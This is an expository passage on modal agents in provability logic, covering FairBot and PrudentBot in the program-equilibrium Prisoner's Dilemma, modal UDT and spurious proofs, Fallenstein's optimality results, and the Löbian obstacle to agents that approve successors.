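To work out a match between modal agents X and Y, we first work out the matches between each of them and the agents on the other's list. These involve agents of lower rank, so repeating this step leads to matches between rank-0 agents, which don't depend on any other matches. Each solved match gives a closed formula that we can substitute into the next one.

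After all the substitutions, only two unknowns remain. Let p be "X cooperates with Y" and q be "Y cooperates with X". X's formula gives an equation for p in terms of q, and Y's gives an equation for q in terms of p. Both unknowns are inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem provides closed formulas that solve the equations.

PA proves that [X(Y)=C] and [Y(X)=C] satisfy these equations too, so by uniqueness they are equivalent to the closed formulas. The result of the match therefore depends only on the formulas of X, Y and the agents on their lists.

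Since the truth value of a closed formula eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds, some system PA+n proves what each agent does. This isn't true of agents in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent could cooperate exactly when the system that combines all the PA+n is consistent. This agent does cooperate, but no PA+n can prove that it does.

A similar substitution shows that modal agents respond only to behavior. If PA proves, for every opponent, that Y and Z take the same action against it, then every modal agent takes the same action against Y as against Z.

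### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted an unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. They defend the last requirement, which may look unkind, by arguing that almost anything that doesn't respond to predictions about us can be described as a CooperateBot. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put this person in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't, and with suitable payoffs the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Going out would spread the virus, which counts as cooperating with it, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

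The example would change if the virus could predict what its host will do and mutate accordingly. It would also change if the person cared about the virus, because the payoffs might no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the post announcing the paper, LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks, saying that we owe them no concessions just because they happen not to fall on us.

PrudentBot meets all of these requirements. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

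- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

With PB for PrudentBot, DB for DefectBot, and the axiom ¬□⊥ of PA+1 written as an assumption, the definition becomes

[PB(X)=C] ↔ □[X(PB)=C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB)=D])

PrudentBot has rank 1, since DefectBot is on its list. Its first condition makes it unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot.

The second condition separates CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot, from agents whose cooperation depends on what the opponent does.

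### A table of matches

We can calculate the matches in order of rank. In this table, T means that "the first agent cooperates with the second" is true at that world. The last column shows the agents' real actions, which we get from the value each row settles on.

| First agent against second | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | T | T | T | T | Cooperates |
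| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | T | F | F | F | Defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | T | F | F | F | Defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | T | T | F | F | Defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | T | T | T | T | Cooperates |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | T | T | T | T | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | T | T | T | T | Cooperates |

**FairBot against itself.** The equation is p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is true. At each later world, p is true at every lower world, so □p is true, and therefore p is too. This table calculation corresponds to the proof by Löb's theorem.

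**FairBot and PrudentBot against DefectBot.** FairBot's condition for cooperating with DefectBot is again equivalent to □⊥, and so is PrudentBot's first condition. PrudentBot's second condition is met, because PA proves that DefectBot defects against a copy of itself.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot provably cooperates, so PrudentBot's first condition holds in every world. The second condition requires a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA refutes that claim, so the condition is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥ and false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3 points, while FairBot gets 2 against the same opponent.

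**PrudentBot against FairBot.** PrudentBot's second condition requires a proof in PA+1 that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That claim is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is an axiom of PA+1, so the condition holds at every world. This leaves p ↔ □q for PrudentBot and q ↔ □p for FairBot. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so both agents cooperate.

**PrudentBot against itself.** The sentence "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot" is also equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the second condition again holds everywhere. This leaves p ↔ □p, so PrudentBot cooperates with its copy.

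We can also read from the rows how strong a system must be to prove each result. PA proves all the cooperative results, and PA+1 proves that FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot. We need PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because the row becomes false only at world 2.

### Why the second condition uses PA+1

PrudentBot would be simpler if both conditions used PA. Barasz and colleagues warn that this version would no longer cooperate with itself, and a table shows why. Call the weaker agent V:

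[V(X)=C] ↔ □[X(V)=C] ∧ □[X(DB)=D]

V's formula against DefectBot is □⊥, the same as PrudentBot's. So "V defects against DefectBot" is ¬□⊥, and when V faces its copy, its second condition is □¬□⊥. The equation for this match is p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "V defects against DefectBot", ¬□⊥ | F | T | T | T |
| "PA proves that V defects against DefectBot", □¬□⊥ | T | F | F | F |
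| □p | T | T | F | F |
| p, "V cooperates with its copy" | T | F | F | F |

At world 1, □p is still true, so the first condition holds, but the second fails. p is therefore false at world 1, which makes □p false from world 2 on. V defects against its copy because PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that V defects against DefectBot.

V defects against every modal agent. At world 0, every boxed formula is true, so a modal agent's formula has the same value there against every opponent. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with V, that value is T. If PA proves that the agent defects against DefectBot, that value is F. PA therefore can't prove both, and at least one of V's conditions always fails. PA+1 avoids this problem because the statements it proves need to hold only from world 1 on.

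### Opponents that need an even stronger system

PA+1 is enough for FairBot, but not for every reasonable opponent. In the forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?*, the opening post asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself. A commenter answers that it is, up to equivalence in GL, if the agent's formula has no boxes inside other boxes. Only four such formulas are unexploitable, where q again stands for the opponent's cooperation:

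- ⊥, which is DefectBot.
- □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and so always defects.
- □q ∧ ¬□⊥, which is false at world 0. Against its copy, q is therefore false at world 0, so □q is false from world 1 on and the agent always defects.
- □q, which is FairBot.

An agent with the formula □□q cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever this agent does, so the agent is unexploitable. Against its copy, the equation is p ↔ □□p. This makes p true at every world, so the agent also cooperates with itself.

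Yet PrudentBot defects against this agent. The agent's formula against DefectBot is □□⊥, so PrudentBot's second condition requires PA+1 to prove ¬□□⊥. That formula expresses the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The agent does defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot searches for a proof of this in too weak a system.

If we replace PA+1 with PA+2 in PrudentBot's second condition, the condition holds at every world, and the two agents cooperate. The stronger PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot. Its formula in that case becomes □□□⊥, which is false only from world 3 on. Barasz and colleagues recommend this kind of change. A higher PA+n in the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents, and it remains unexploitable because the first condition stays the same.

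### What rank-0 agents cannot do

PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot. It needs a check of this kind because Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent, meaning one that considers only how its opponent plays against the agent itself, can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot.

Let X be a rank-0 agent with the formula φ(q), and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. Let p be "X cooperates with FairBot". The proof has four steps:

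1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves p, so PA ⊢ p. By D1, PA ⊢ □p.
2. FairBot's cooperation with X is equivalent to □p, so p is equivalent to φ(□p).
3. PA proves □p, so it proves that □p is equivalent to ⊤. It can therefore replace □p with ⊤ in φ, which makes p equivalent to φ(⊤).
4. CooperateBot's cooperation is equivalent to ⊤, so φ(⊤) is equivalent to "X cooperates with CooperateBot". PA proves p, so it proves this too.

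Once PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with X, a rank-0 formula gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so X cooperates with CooperateBot.

This proof works only if the cooperation with FairBot is mutual. For example, the rank-0 agent with the formula ¬□q cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It defects against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, its equation is p ↔ ¬□□p, which makes p false at worlds 0 and 1 and true from world 2 on. The agent therefore cooperates with FairBot, but PA doesn't prove this, so FairBot defects and the agent gets 0 points.

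A rank-0 agent can, however, cooperate with itself and defect against CooperateBot. In the forum discussion *Yet More Modal Combat*, a commenter uses the name EsotericBot for an agent that cooperates only if its opponent does, "but not obviously". One way to express this idea in GL is an agent that cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates but PA does not:

¬□q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → q)

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so this agent defects against it. When the agent plays a copy of itself, the statement that it cooperates is false at world 0 and true at every later world. PA therefore doesn't prove the statement, but PA+1 does, so both copies cooperate.

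The same agent can't cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when a certain proof exists, and PA can verify that proof if it exists. So whenever FairBot cooperates, PA can prove that it does, which makes its cooperation too "obvious" for the agent to cooperate in return.

### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot improves on FairBot in the matches above, but no program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any agent X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so every other program gets more points against that opponent than X does. Modal agents can't recognize source code in this way, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to optimality that remain even for them.

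TrollBot rewards agents for wrongly cooperating with DefectBot. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition, so it gets 2 points against TrollBot. PrudentBot doesn't, so TrollBot defects against it, and PrudentBot, which also defects, gets 1 point.

The same problem arises for any two modal agents X and Y that act differently against some modal agent W, because each does better than the other against some opponent. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Some system PA+n proves that X cooperates with W, so we can define an agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. This agent cooperates with X and defects against Y, so X gets at least 2 points and Y at most 1. To favor Y instead, we replace "cooperates with W" with "defects against W" in the agent's definition. A useful definition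 of "best" therefore can't require an agent to do at least as well as every other agent in every match.

**JustBot imitates FairBot.** JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's source code and cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It does not check how X acts toward JustBot itself. A program that cooperates with that exact FairBot and defects against everything else therefore gets 3 points against JustBot. PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates while the program defects.

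No modal agent can get the 3 points available for defecting against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. JustBot and FairBot cooperate under exactly the same condition, so PA proves that they act alike against everyone, and every modal agent must therefore treat them alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot and hence with JustBot.

**WaitFairBot is too slow for any given agent.** For each number K there is a WaitFairBot, here W, defined by

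[W(X)=C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W)=C])

The first part states that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves that X cooperates with W. Since PA+K is in fact consistent, W acts like a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. But the first part is false at worlds 0 to K, so at those worlds W defects against everyone, as DefectBot does.

Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with W if K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues only sketch a proof, because the full version had grown too long for their paper, but the chain of worlds gives a short one:

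1. X defects against DefectBot, so there is a world from which "X cooperates with DefectBot" is always false. Choose K at least that large.
2. X's action at world K depends only on what its opponent does at worlds below K. There, W behaves exactly like DefectBot, so X defects against W at world K.
3. At every world above K, W's second part requires X to have cooperated at world K. X didn't, so W defects at all of these worlds too.

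W therefore does defect against X. Cooperation was possible, since a FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) achieves it with this W, but that FairBot will fail against a WaitFairBot with a larger K. LaVictoire's explanation is that a modal agent checks only finitely many levels of the hierarchy of proof systems, and opponents that look the same at all those levels may require different actions.

A reader's comment on LaVictoire's post describes a family of "pseudo tit-for-tat" agents against which PrudentBot does worse than FairBot. The level 0 agent is CooperateBot. The agent at each higher level simulates its opponent's match against the agent one level down and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PA then has no proof that level 1 cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it, and the same happens at every later level. PrudentBot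 gets 3 points at level 0 and 1 point at every other level. FairBot cooperates with level 0, so level 1 cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates with level 1 too. The same happens at every later level, so FairBot gets 2 points at every level.

These agents aren't strictly modal, because they copy actions without putting them inside a box. Still, the example weakens the case for always defecting against CooperateBot. That policy earns one extra point against CooperateBot itself, but it can lose points against other opponents that base their actions on how we treated CooperateBot.

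Barasz and colleagues considered PrudentBot "good enough" against opponents we might realistically expect. Some of those opponents ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, while others respond to them sensibly, as FairBot does. The researchers didn't expect agents like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal way to exclude them. They left open whether modal agents have a natural and useful definition of optimality, and suggested that formulas with quantifiers over agents might avoid some of the obstacles to finding one. With such formulas, an agent could check, for example, whether its opponent is provably unexploitable.

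### Programs that calculate and check the matches

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out the result when two modal agents play each other. Like the calculations above, it uses worlds and fixed points instead of searching through proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as a Haskell program that calculates the agents' actions efficiently, and Barasz and colleagues used it to double-check their results.

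The program also helped the group find PrudentBot. They already had an agent called Masquerade that met most of their requirements, but it cooperated only with some more complicated variants of FairBot, not with the original. According to LaVictoire, they found nothing better until they had the program.

A calculation of this kind depends on the program being correct and on the theorems that connect worlds with arithmetic. A proof assistant can also check such theorems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that A. M. Berns's 2026 library ModalAgents formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean 4. Provability in ModalAgents is unbounded, as in GL, so the library doesn't deal with proof length. It also lacks the evaluator that Duclaux and colleagues use in their own formalization to define what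 a program does when it runs. Their work and *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which formalizes nine programs in Lean 4, instead cover agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

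## Computing what a single agent decides

The calculations for matches between two programs also work for a single agent facing a decision problem. The agent searches for proofs of conditionals such as "if I take this action, I get $10", and chooses an action based on what it finds. These conditionals mention the agent's own action, so its definition refers to itself even without an opponent. Because of this self-reference, one rule that looks sensible takes the $5 in a choice between $5 and $10.

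### From programs to equations

We can treat a decision problem as a program that runs the agent and returns an outcome. Let A₅ and A₁₀ be the sentences "the agent takes the $5" and "the agent takes the $10". The agent takes exactly one of the bills, so A₁₀ is equivalent to ¬A₅. Let U₁₀, U₅ and U₀ state that the agent ends up with $10, $5 or nothing. One set of equations gives the outcome from the action:

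U₁₀ ↔ A₁₀
U₅ ↔ A₅
U₀ ↔ ⊥

Another set of equations gives the action from what PA proves about conditionals such as A₁₀ → U₁₀. Every action and outcome in these equations must be inside a box, but in the equations for the outcome they don't have to be. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that the two sets differ because the problem's program can run the agent to see what it does, while the agent can't run that program in return without an endless regress and so has to rely on proofs.

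Substituting the outcome equations into the agent's equations puts every action inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem the equations have exactly one solution.

### A rule that takes the $5

Rule 1 takes the $5 if PA proves both "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $0". Otherwise it takes the $10. This seems safe, since the $10 bill is never worth $0. As an equation, the rule is

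A₅ ↔ □(A₅ → U₅) ∧ □(A₁₀ → U₀)

U₅ is equivalent to A₅, so the first conditional is a tautology and its box is true at every world. U₀ is equivalent to ⊥, so the second conditional is equivalent to ¬A₁₀, which is A₅. This leaves

A₅ ↔ □A₅

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A₅, and the agent takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a slightly more general rule. Its agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields x and the $10 yields y, for any x greater than y among 0, 5 and 10. If the search has no limit, the extra cases make no difference. They all have x = 10, so the agent would have to prove both "if I take the $5, I get $10", which is equivalent to ¬A₅, and "if I take the $10, I get y", which is equivalent to A₅. That would be a proof of ⊥, and □⊥ already implies □A₅, so the equation is still A₅ ↔ □A₅.

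PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. Since A → B is false only if A is true and B is false, PA also proves every conditional that starts with A₁₀, including both "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get $10". The conditional about $0 is true as a sentence of arithmetic but false as a claim about what would happen if the agent took the $10, which is how Rule 1 uses it. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of this kind spurious.

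The outcome also depends on which action is the default. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that the agent takes the $10 if PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10 and taking the $5 yields $0, and otherwise takes the $5. The equation becomes A₁₀ ↔ □A₁₀, and the agent takes the $10. This is the better choice, but the agent makes it because of an equally spurious proof that taking the $5 yields nothing.

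### A rule that takes the $10

An agent using Rule 2 goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action that PA proves to yield that outcome. If it finds no proof for any pair, it takes a default action. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present this rule as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it wherever that algorithm runs. *A primer on provability logic* credits Slepnev with the idea of stating such a rule in provability logic, and the result is called modal UDT.

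Suppose the rule tries the $5 before the $10. The best outcome is $10, so it first looks for a proof of A₅ → U₁₀ and takes the $5 if there is one. Next it looks for a proof of A₁₀ → U₁₀. That conditional is a tautology, so the search never goes further. The agent therefore takes the $5 only if PA proves A₅ → U₁₀, which is equivalent to ¬A₅:

A₅ ↔ □¬A₅

We can solve this equation world by world:

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
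|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬A₅ | T | F | F | F |
| A₅ | T | F | F | F |
| A₁₀ | F | T | T | T |

A₅ is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent really takes the $10.

The equations for the two rules differ only by a negation. Under Rule 1, a proof that the agent takes the $5 causes it to take the $5, which makes the proved sentence true. Under Rule 2, a proof that the agent doesn't take the $5 would cause it to take the $5, which would make the proved sentence false. PA proves only true sentences, so no such proof exists. Under this rule, each action is true at some world, so PA refutes neither action and can't prove a conditional about either one by refuting its antecedent. PA also can't prove that the agent takes the $10, because that sentence is equivalent to PA's consistency.

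If Rule 2 tries the $10 first, it finds its proof immediately, and PA proves A₁₀. PA then refutes A₅ and proves the spurious conditional "if I take the $5, I get $10". This is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument that spurious proofs can't mislead an agent that follows Rule 2. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action a. Then PA also proves that a yields the best outcome, so the search stops at the best outcome, either at a or at an action it tries earlier. It can't stop at a, because the agent would then take a and PA would have proved a false sentence. So the agent takes an earlier action that PA proves to yield the best outcome, and since PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

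An agent "plays chicken with the universe" when it takes an action because it has proved that it won't take it. According to MIRI's summary of a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs can guarantee optimal behavior only by playing chicken.

The argument applies only to an agent that uses the rule on itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the rule to a program that always outputs Low, in a problem where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. If the rule tries Med before High, it recommends Med, because PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that if the program outputs Med, it gets 3.

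### Playing against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent. Both players do the same thing, so the agent gets 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and the outcomes 3 and 0 are impossible. Let c be "the agent cooperates", and suppose Rule 2 tries cooperation first. Its search goes as follows:

1. If PA proves that cooperating yields 3, which is equivalent to ¬c, cooperate.
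2. If PA proves that defecting yields 3, which is equivalent to c, defect.
3. If PA proves that cooperating yields 2, which is a tautology, cooperate.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬c | T | F | F | F |
| □c | T | T | F | F |
| c | T | F | T | T |

The agent cooperates, and proving this requires PA+2, since c has the same row as □□⊥ → □⊥. Two FairBots reach the same outcome with a proof in PA because each needs a proof that the other cooperates, whereas this agent needs only a proof of what its cooperation would yield.

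### When PA is too weak

Rule 2 can fail if PA can't prove what the actions lead to. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, L or R. If PA is consistent, L pays $10 and R pays nothing. If PA is inconsistent, R pays $10 and L pays nothing. The best choice is L, but PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that L pays $10.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
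|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that L yields $10 | T | F | F | F |
| PA proves that R yields $10 | T | T | F | F |
| PA proves that L yields $0 | T | T | T | F |
| PA proves that R yields $0 | T | T | T | T |
| The agent presses | L | R | L | R |

The rule finds no proof in PA of a better outcome, then finds a proof that R yields nothing, so it presses R. If it searches in PA+1 instead, it immediately finds a proof that L yields $10, and it presses L.

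Benja Fallenstein generalized this remedy in November 2014. The result covers decision problems in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does. Formally, a decision problem is a list of modal formulas P₁(a), ..., Pₙ(a), where a stands for the list of possible actions a₁, ..., aₘ, and Pⱼ(a) states that the jth-best outcome occurs. GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. The problem is provably extensional if

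GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a ↔ b means that a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₂, and so on. In other words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

Every problem whose formulas mention the actions only outside boxes is provably extensional, including all the examples so far. A problem that depends on what PA can prove about the agent may not be. For example, an agent that always takes action 1 does the same thing as an agent that takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent, but PA proves only that the first one takes action 1. A problem that rewards an agent when PA proves that it takes action 1 therefore gives the two agents different outcomes.

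Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true closed formula φ such that Rule 2, searching for proofs in PA with the added axiom φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. Here, an agent is any list of closed formulas of which GL proves that exactly one is true.

The proof has three steps:

1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes i. By extensionality, every agent that takes i gets f(i). Let φ state all these facts, one for each action. It is a true closed formula.
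2. PA with φ proves "if I take action i, I get outcome f(i)" for every i. The search therefore stops at the best available outcome, if it hasn't stopped earlier.
3. The axioms are true, so whatever conditional the search stops at is true as well, and the agent gets the outcome it mentions. No agent can get a better outcome than the best f(i), so the search can't have stopped at one.

This result is modest on its own, since φ specifies what every action leads to. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a consistency axiom is enough. The formula φ is closed and true, so some PA+n proves it, and an agent using Rule 2 gets the best outcome if it searches for proofs in that system or any higher one.

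The chain of worlds also gives a value for n. A true closed formula with nesting depth d is true from world d on, so PA+d proves it. Rule 2 with PA+n is therefore optimal on every provably extensional problem whose formulas have nesting depth at most n. PA is enough for the choice between $5 and $10, which has depth 0, and PA+1 is enough for the button problem, which has depth 1.

### "Evil" problems

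No single PA+n is enough for every provably extensional problem. Fallenstein proved this by formalizing an argument from the LessWrong user drnickbone. The proof applies to every modal decision theory, meaning any rule that gives the agent's action by formulas in which the outcomes appear only inside boxes. If there are at least two actions and two outcomes, each such theory gets the second-best outcome on some provably extensional problem where a simple alternative gets the best.

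The problem compares the agent's action with the action T takes on this same problem. It gives the second-best outcome if they match and the best if they differ. The definition is circular, but T's formulas are modalized, so the fixed-point theorem gives a list B of closed formulas that describe T's action. We can then write B into the problem as a fixed list:

P₁(a) is ¬(a ↔ B)
P₂(a) is a ↔ B

No further outcomes ever occur. The agent's action a appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. When T faces this problem, a equals B, and T gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome.

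Suppose Rule 2 with PA has two actions and tries action 1 first. On its own evil problem, it cannot get the best outcome, just as it could not get 3 points against a copy of itself. Its equation is therefore the same as in that match, with action 1 in place of cooperation. This makes "the agent takes action 1" equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. The formula is true, so the agent takes action 1, which means that action 1 yields the second-best outcome and action 2 the best. The formula has nesting depth 2, so Rule 2 with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

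Every PA+n, including PA+2, has its own evil problem. By the depth bound, that problem must have a nesting depth greater than n. So no single n works for every problem, even though each problem has some n that works.

Whether an agent's failure on its evil problem is a fault depends on what we compare it with. Another agent would have done better, but if the same agent had taken a different action, the problem would have contained that action instead, and the agent would still have gotten the second-best outcome. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that the optimality result uses the first comparison, although the second "seems to be what we really care about". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and researchers at MIRI chose to compare different agents because it looked easier, and they soon had a first version of the theorem.

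### When the outcome depends on what PA proves

The optimality result doesn't extend to problems that reward or punish an agent for what PA can prove about it. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two such problems that no single modal decision theory can solve together. One gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action a, and the other exactly when PA proves that it doesn't. Each problem can be solved separately, the first by an agent that always takes a and the second by one that never does.

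No single modal decision theory solves both problems. If one did, PA would prove that it takes action a in one problem and that it doesn't in the other, so both sentences would be true at every world, including world 0. But every boxed formula is true at world 0, so a modal decision theory takes the same action at that world in every problem.

Fallenstein also found a version of the choice between $5 and $10 in which Rule 2 takes the $5. The $10 bill is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing:

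U₁₀ ↔ A₁₀ ∧ ¬□¬A₁₀
U₅ ↔ A₅
U₀ ↔ A₁₀ ∧ □¬A₁₀

An agent that always takes the $10 gets $10, because PA doesn't prove that it won't. Suppose Rule 2 again tries the $5 first:

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the $5 yields $10, □A₁₀ | T | F | F | F |
| PA proves that the $10 yields $10 | T | T | F | F |
| □¬A₁₀ | T | T | F | F |
| A₁₀ | F | T | F | F |

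The agent takes the $10 only at world 1, where □¬A₁₀ is true and the bill is worthless. PA therefore proves "if I take the $10, I get $0", and the agent takes the $5.

This proof isn't spurious in the earlier sense, because PA doesn't refute A₁₀. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't refute the action. By that definition, taking the $10 leads to $0 here and the agent chooses correctly, even though the bill is worth $10.

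A stronger proof system helps only if the rule tries the actions in the right order. If it tries the $10 first, it still takes the $5 with PA, but it takes the $10 with PA+1. If it tries the $5 first, it takes the $5 with every PA+n. In that case, the only world where it takes the $10 is world n + 1. It takes the $5 at all lower worlds, so □¬A₁₀ is true at world n + 1 and the $10 bill is again worthless there.

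Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended Barasz and Herreshoff's program to calculate what Rule 2 does. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if PA proves that the agent takes only that box, and otherwise it is empty. According to the program, Rule 2 with PA takes its default action, whichever that is. Fallenstein and Soares had derived a different answer on a whiteboard, and they found a mistake in that proof when they rechecked it.

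The calculation by worlds agrees with the program. If the rule tries the closed box alone first, the agent takes one box at world 0, both at worlds 1 and 2, and one at world 3. By then, every conditional in its search has been false at some world, so from world 4 on it finds no proof and takes the default. The agent doesn't win the million with either default, because PA can't prove that it takes only the closed box. It gets nothing if the default is to take one box and $1,000 if the default is to take both.

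## Why an agent cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may be faster or better informed, so the parent can't work out all the successor's future actions in advance. It has to approve the successor based on general facts about how the successor chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement and called it the Vingean Principle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust*.

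For each action a, let φ be the sentence "action a is safe". The successor takes action a only if φ is provable, written □φ. If the parent could establish □φ → φ for every action, it could conclude that every action the successor takes is safe.

### The Löbian obstacle

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The parent can therefore get this guarantee only for actions that PA proves safe, so it still has to do the case-by-case checking it wanted to avoid. If φ is the claim that an unsafe action is safe, PA doesn't prove φ, because PA is sound. This makes □φ → φ true, but PA can't prove that implication. A system that proved □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in that system, would prove every sentence, including "setting off the bomb is safe".

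Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the same phenomenon makes FairBots cooperate, since their definitions let PA prove □φ → φ when φ is "both cooperate". The successor's definition does not let PA prove this implication when φ is "action a is safe". The obstacle arises when proofs can be of any length. For any fixed limit k on proof length, PA does prove □ₖφ → φ.

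*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all search for proofs in PA. Each can continue, quit or explode, and ideally they would all continue. Each agent follows Rule 2, except that it looks for proofs that an action yields at least a given payoff.

Suppose the next agent first searches for a proof that exploding pays well. At world 0 every boxed formula is true, including the one that says PA proves exploding pays well, so the next agent explodes there. In reality PA has no such proof, so the next agent does something else. But PA can't prove a sentence that is false at world 0, so the current agent can't prove that continuing avoids an explosion.

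### A ladder of proof systems

A parent with a stronger proof system can do better. PA+1 is enough if the safety claim has the form "no number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. An example is "at no step n does this program delete the file". If such a claim is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by calculation and so refute the claim. If PA also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves □φ → φ for every φ of this form.

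PA+1 doesn't prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ. For instance, it doesn't prove □□⊥ → □⊥, where φ is □⊥. To cover every φ, we can add all the sentences □φ → φ to PA as axioms. We call the result the level 1 system. Adding the same kind of axioms about level 1 proofs gives level 2, and so on.

An agent at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8. The tenth successor uses plain PA and can't approve a successor in the same way. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even if it is better in every other way.

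Starting at a higher level delays the end of the sequence but does not prevent it. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman extended such sequences past all the finite levels, as Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) recount in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. An agent at the first infinite level, which combines all the finite ones, could build a successor at level one million. But that successor is at a finite level, and every descending sequence of levels eventually ends, even if it includes infinite levels.

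### An endless descent and a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper offers two ways to avoid running out of levels. One uses an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves that the next is consistent. A version of it defines Tₙ as PA plus this axiom:

If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory. The diagonal lemma lets the definition refer to the whole sequence. If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can check by calculation that the condition holds, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, the axioms would add nothing from some n on, leaving an ordinary finite chain of theories that each prove the next one consistent. From this and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can prove that every Tₙ is consistent.

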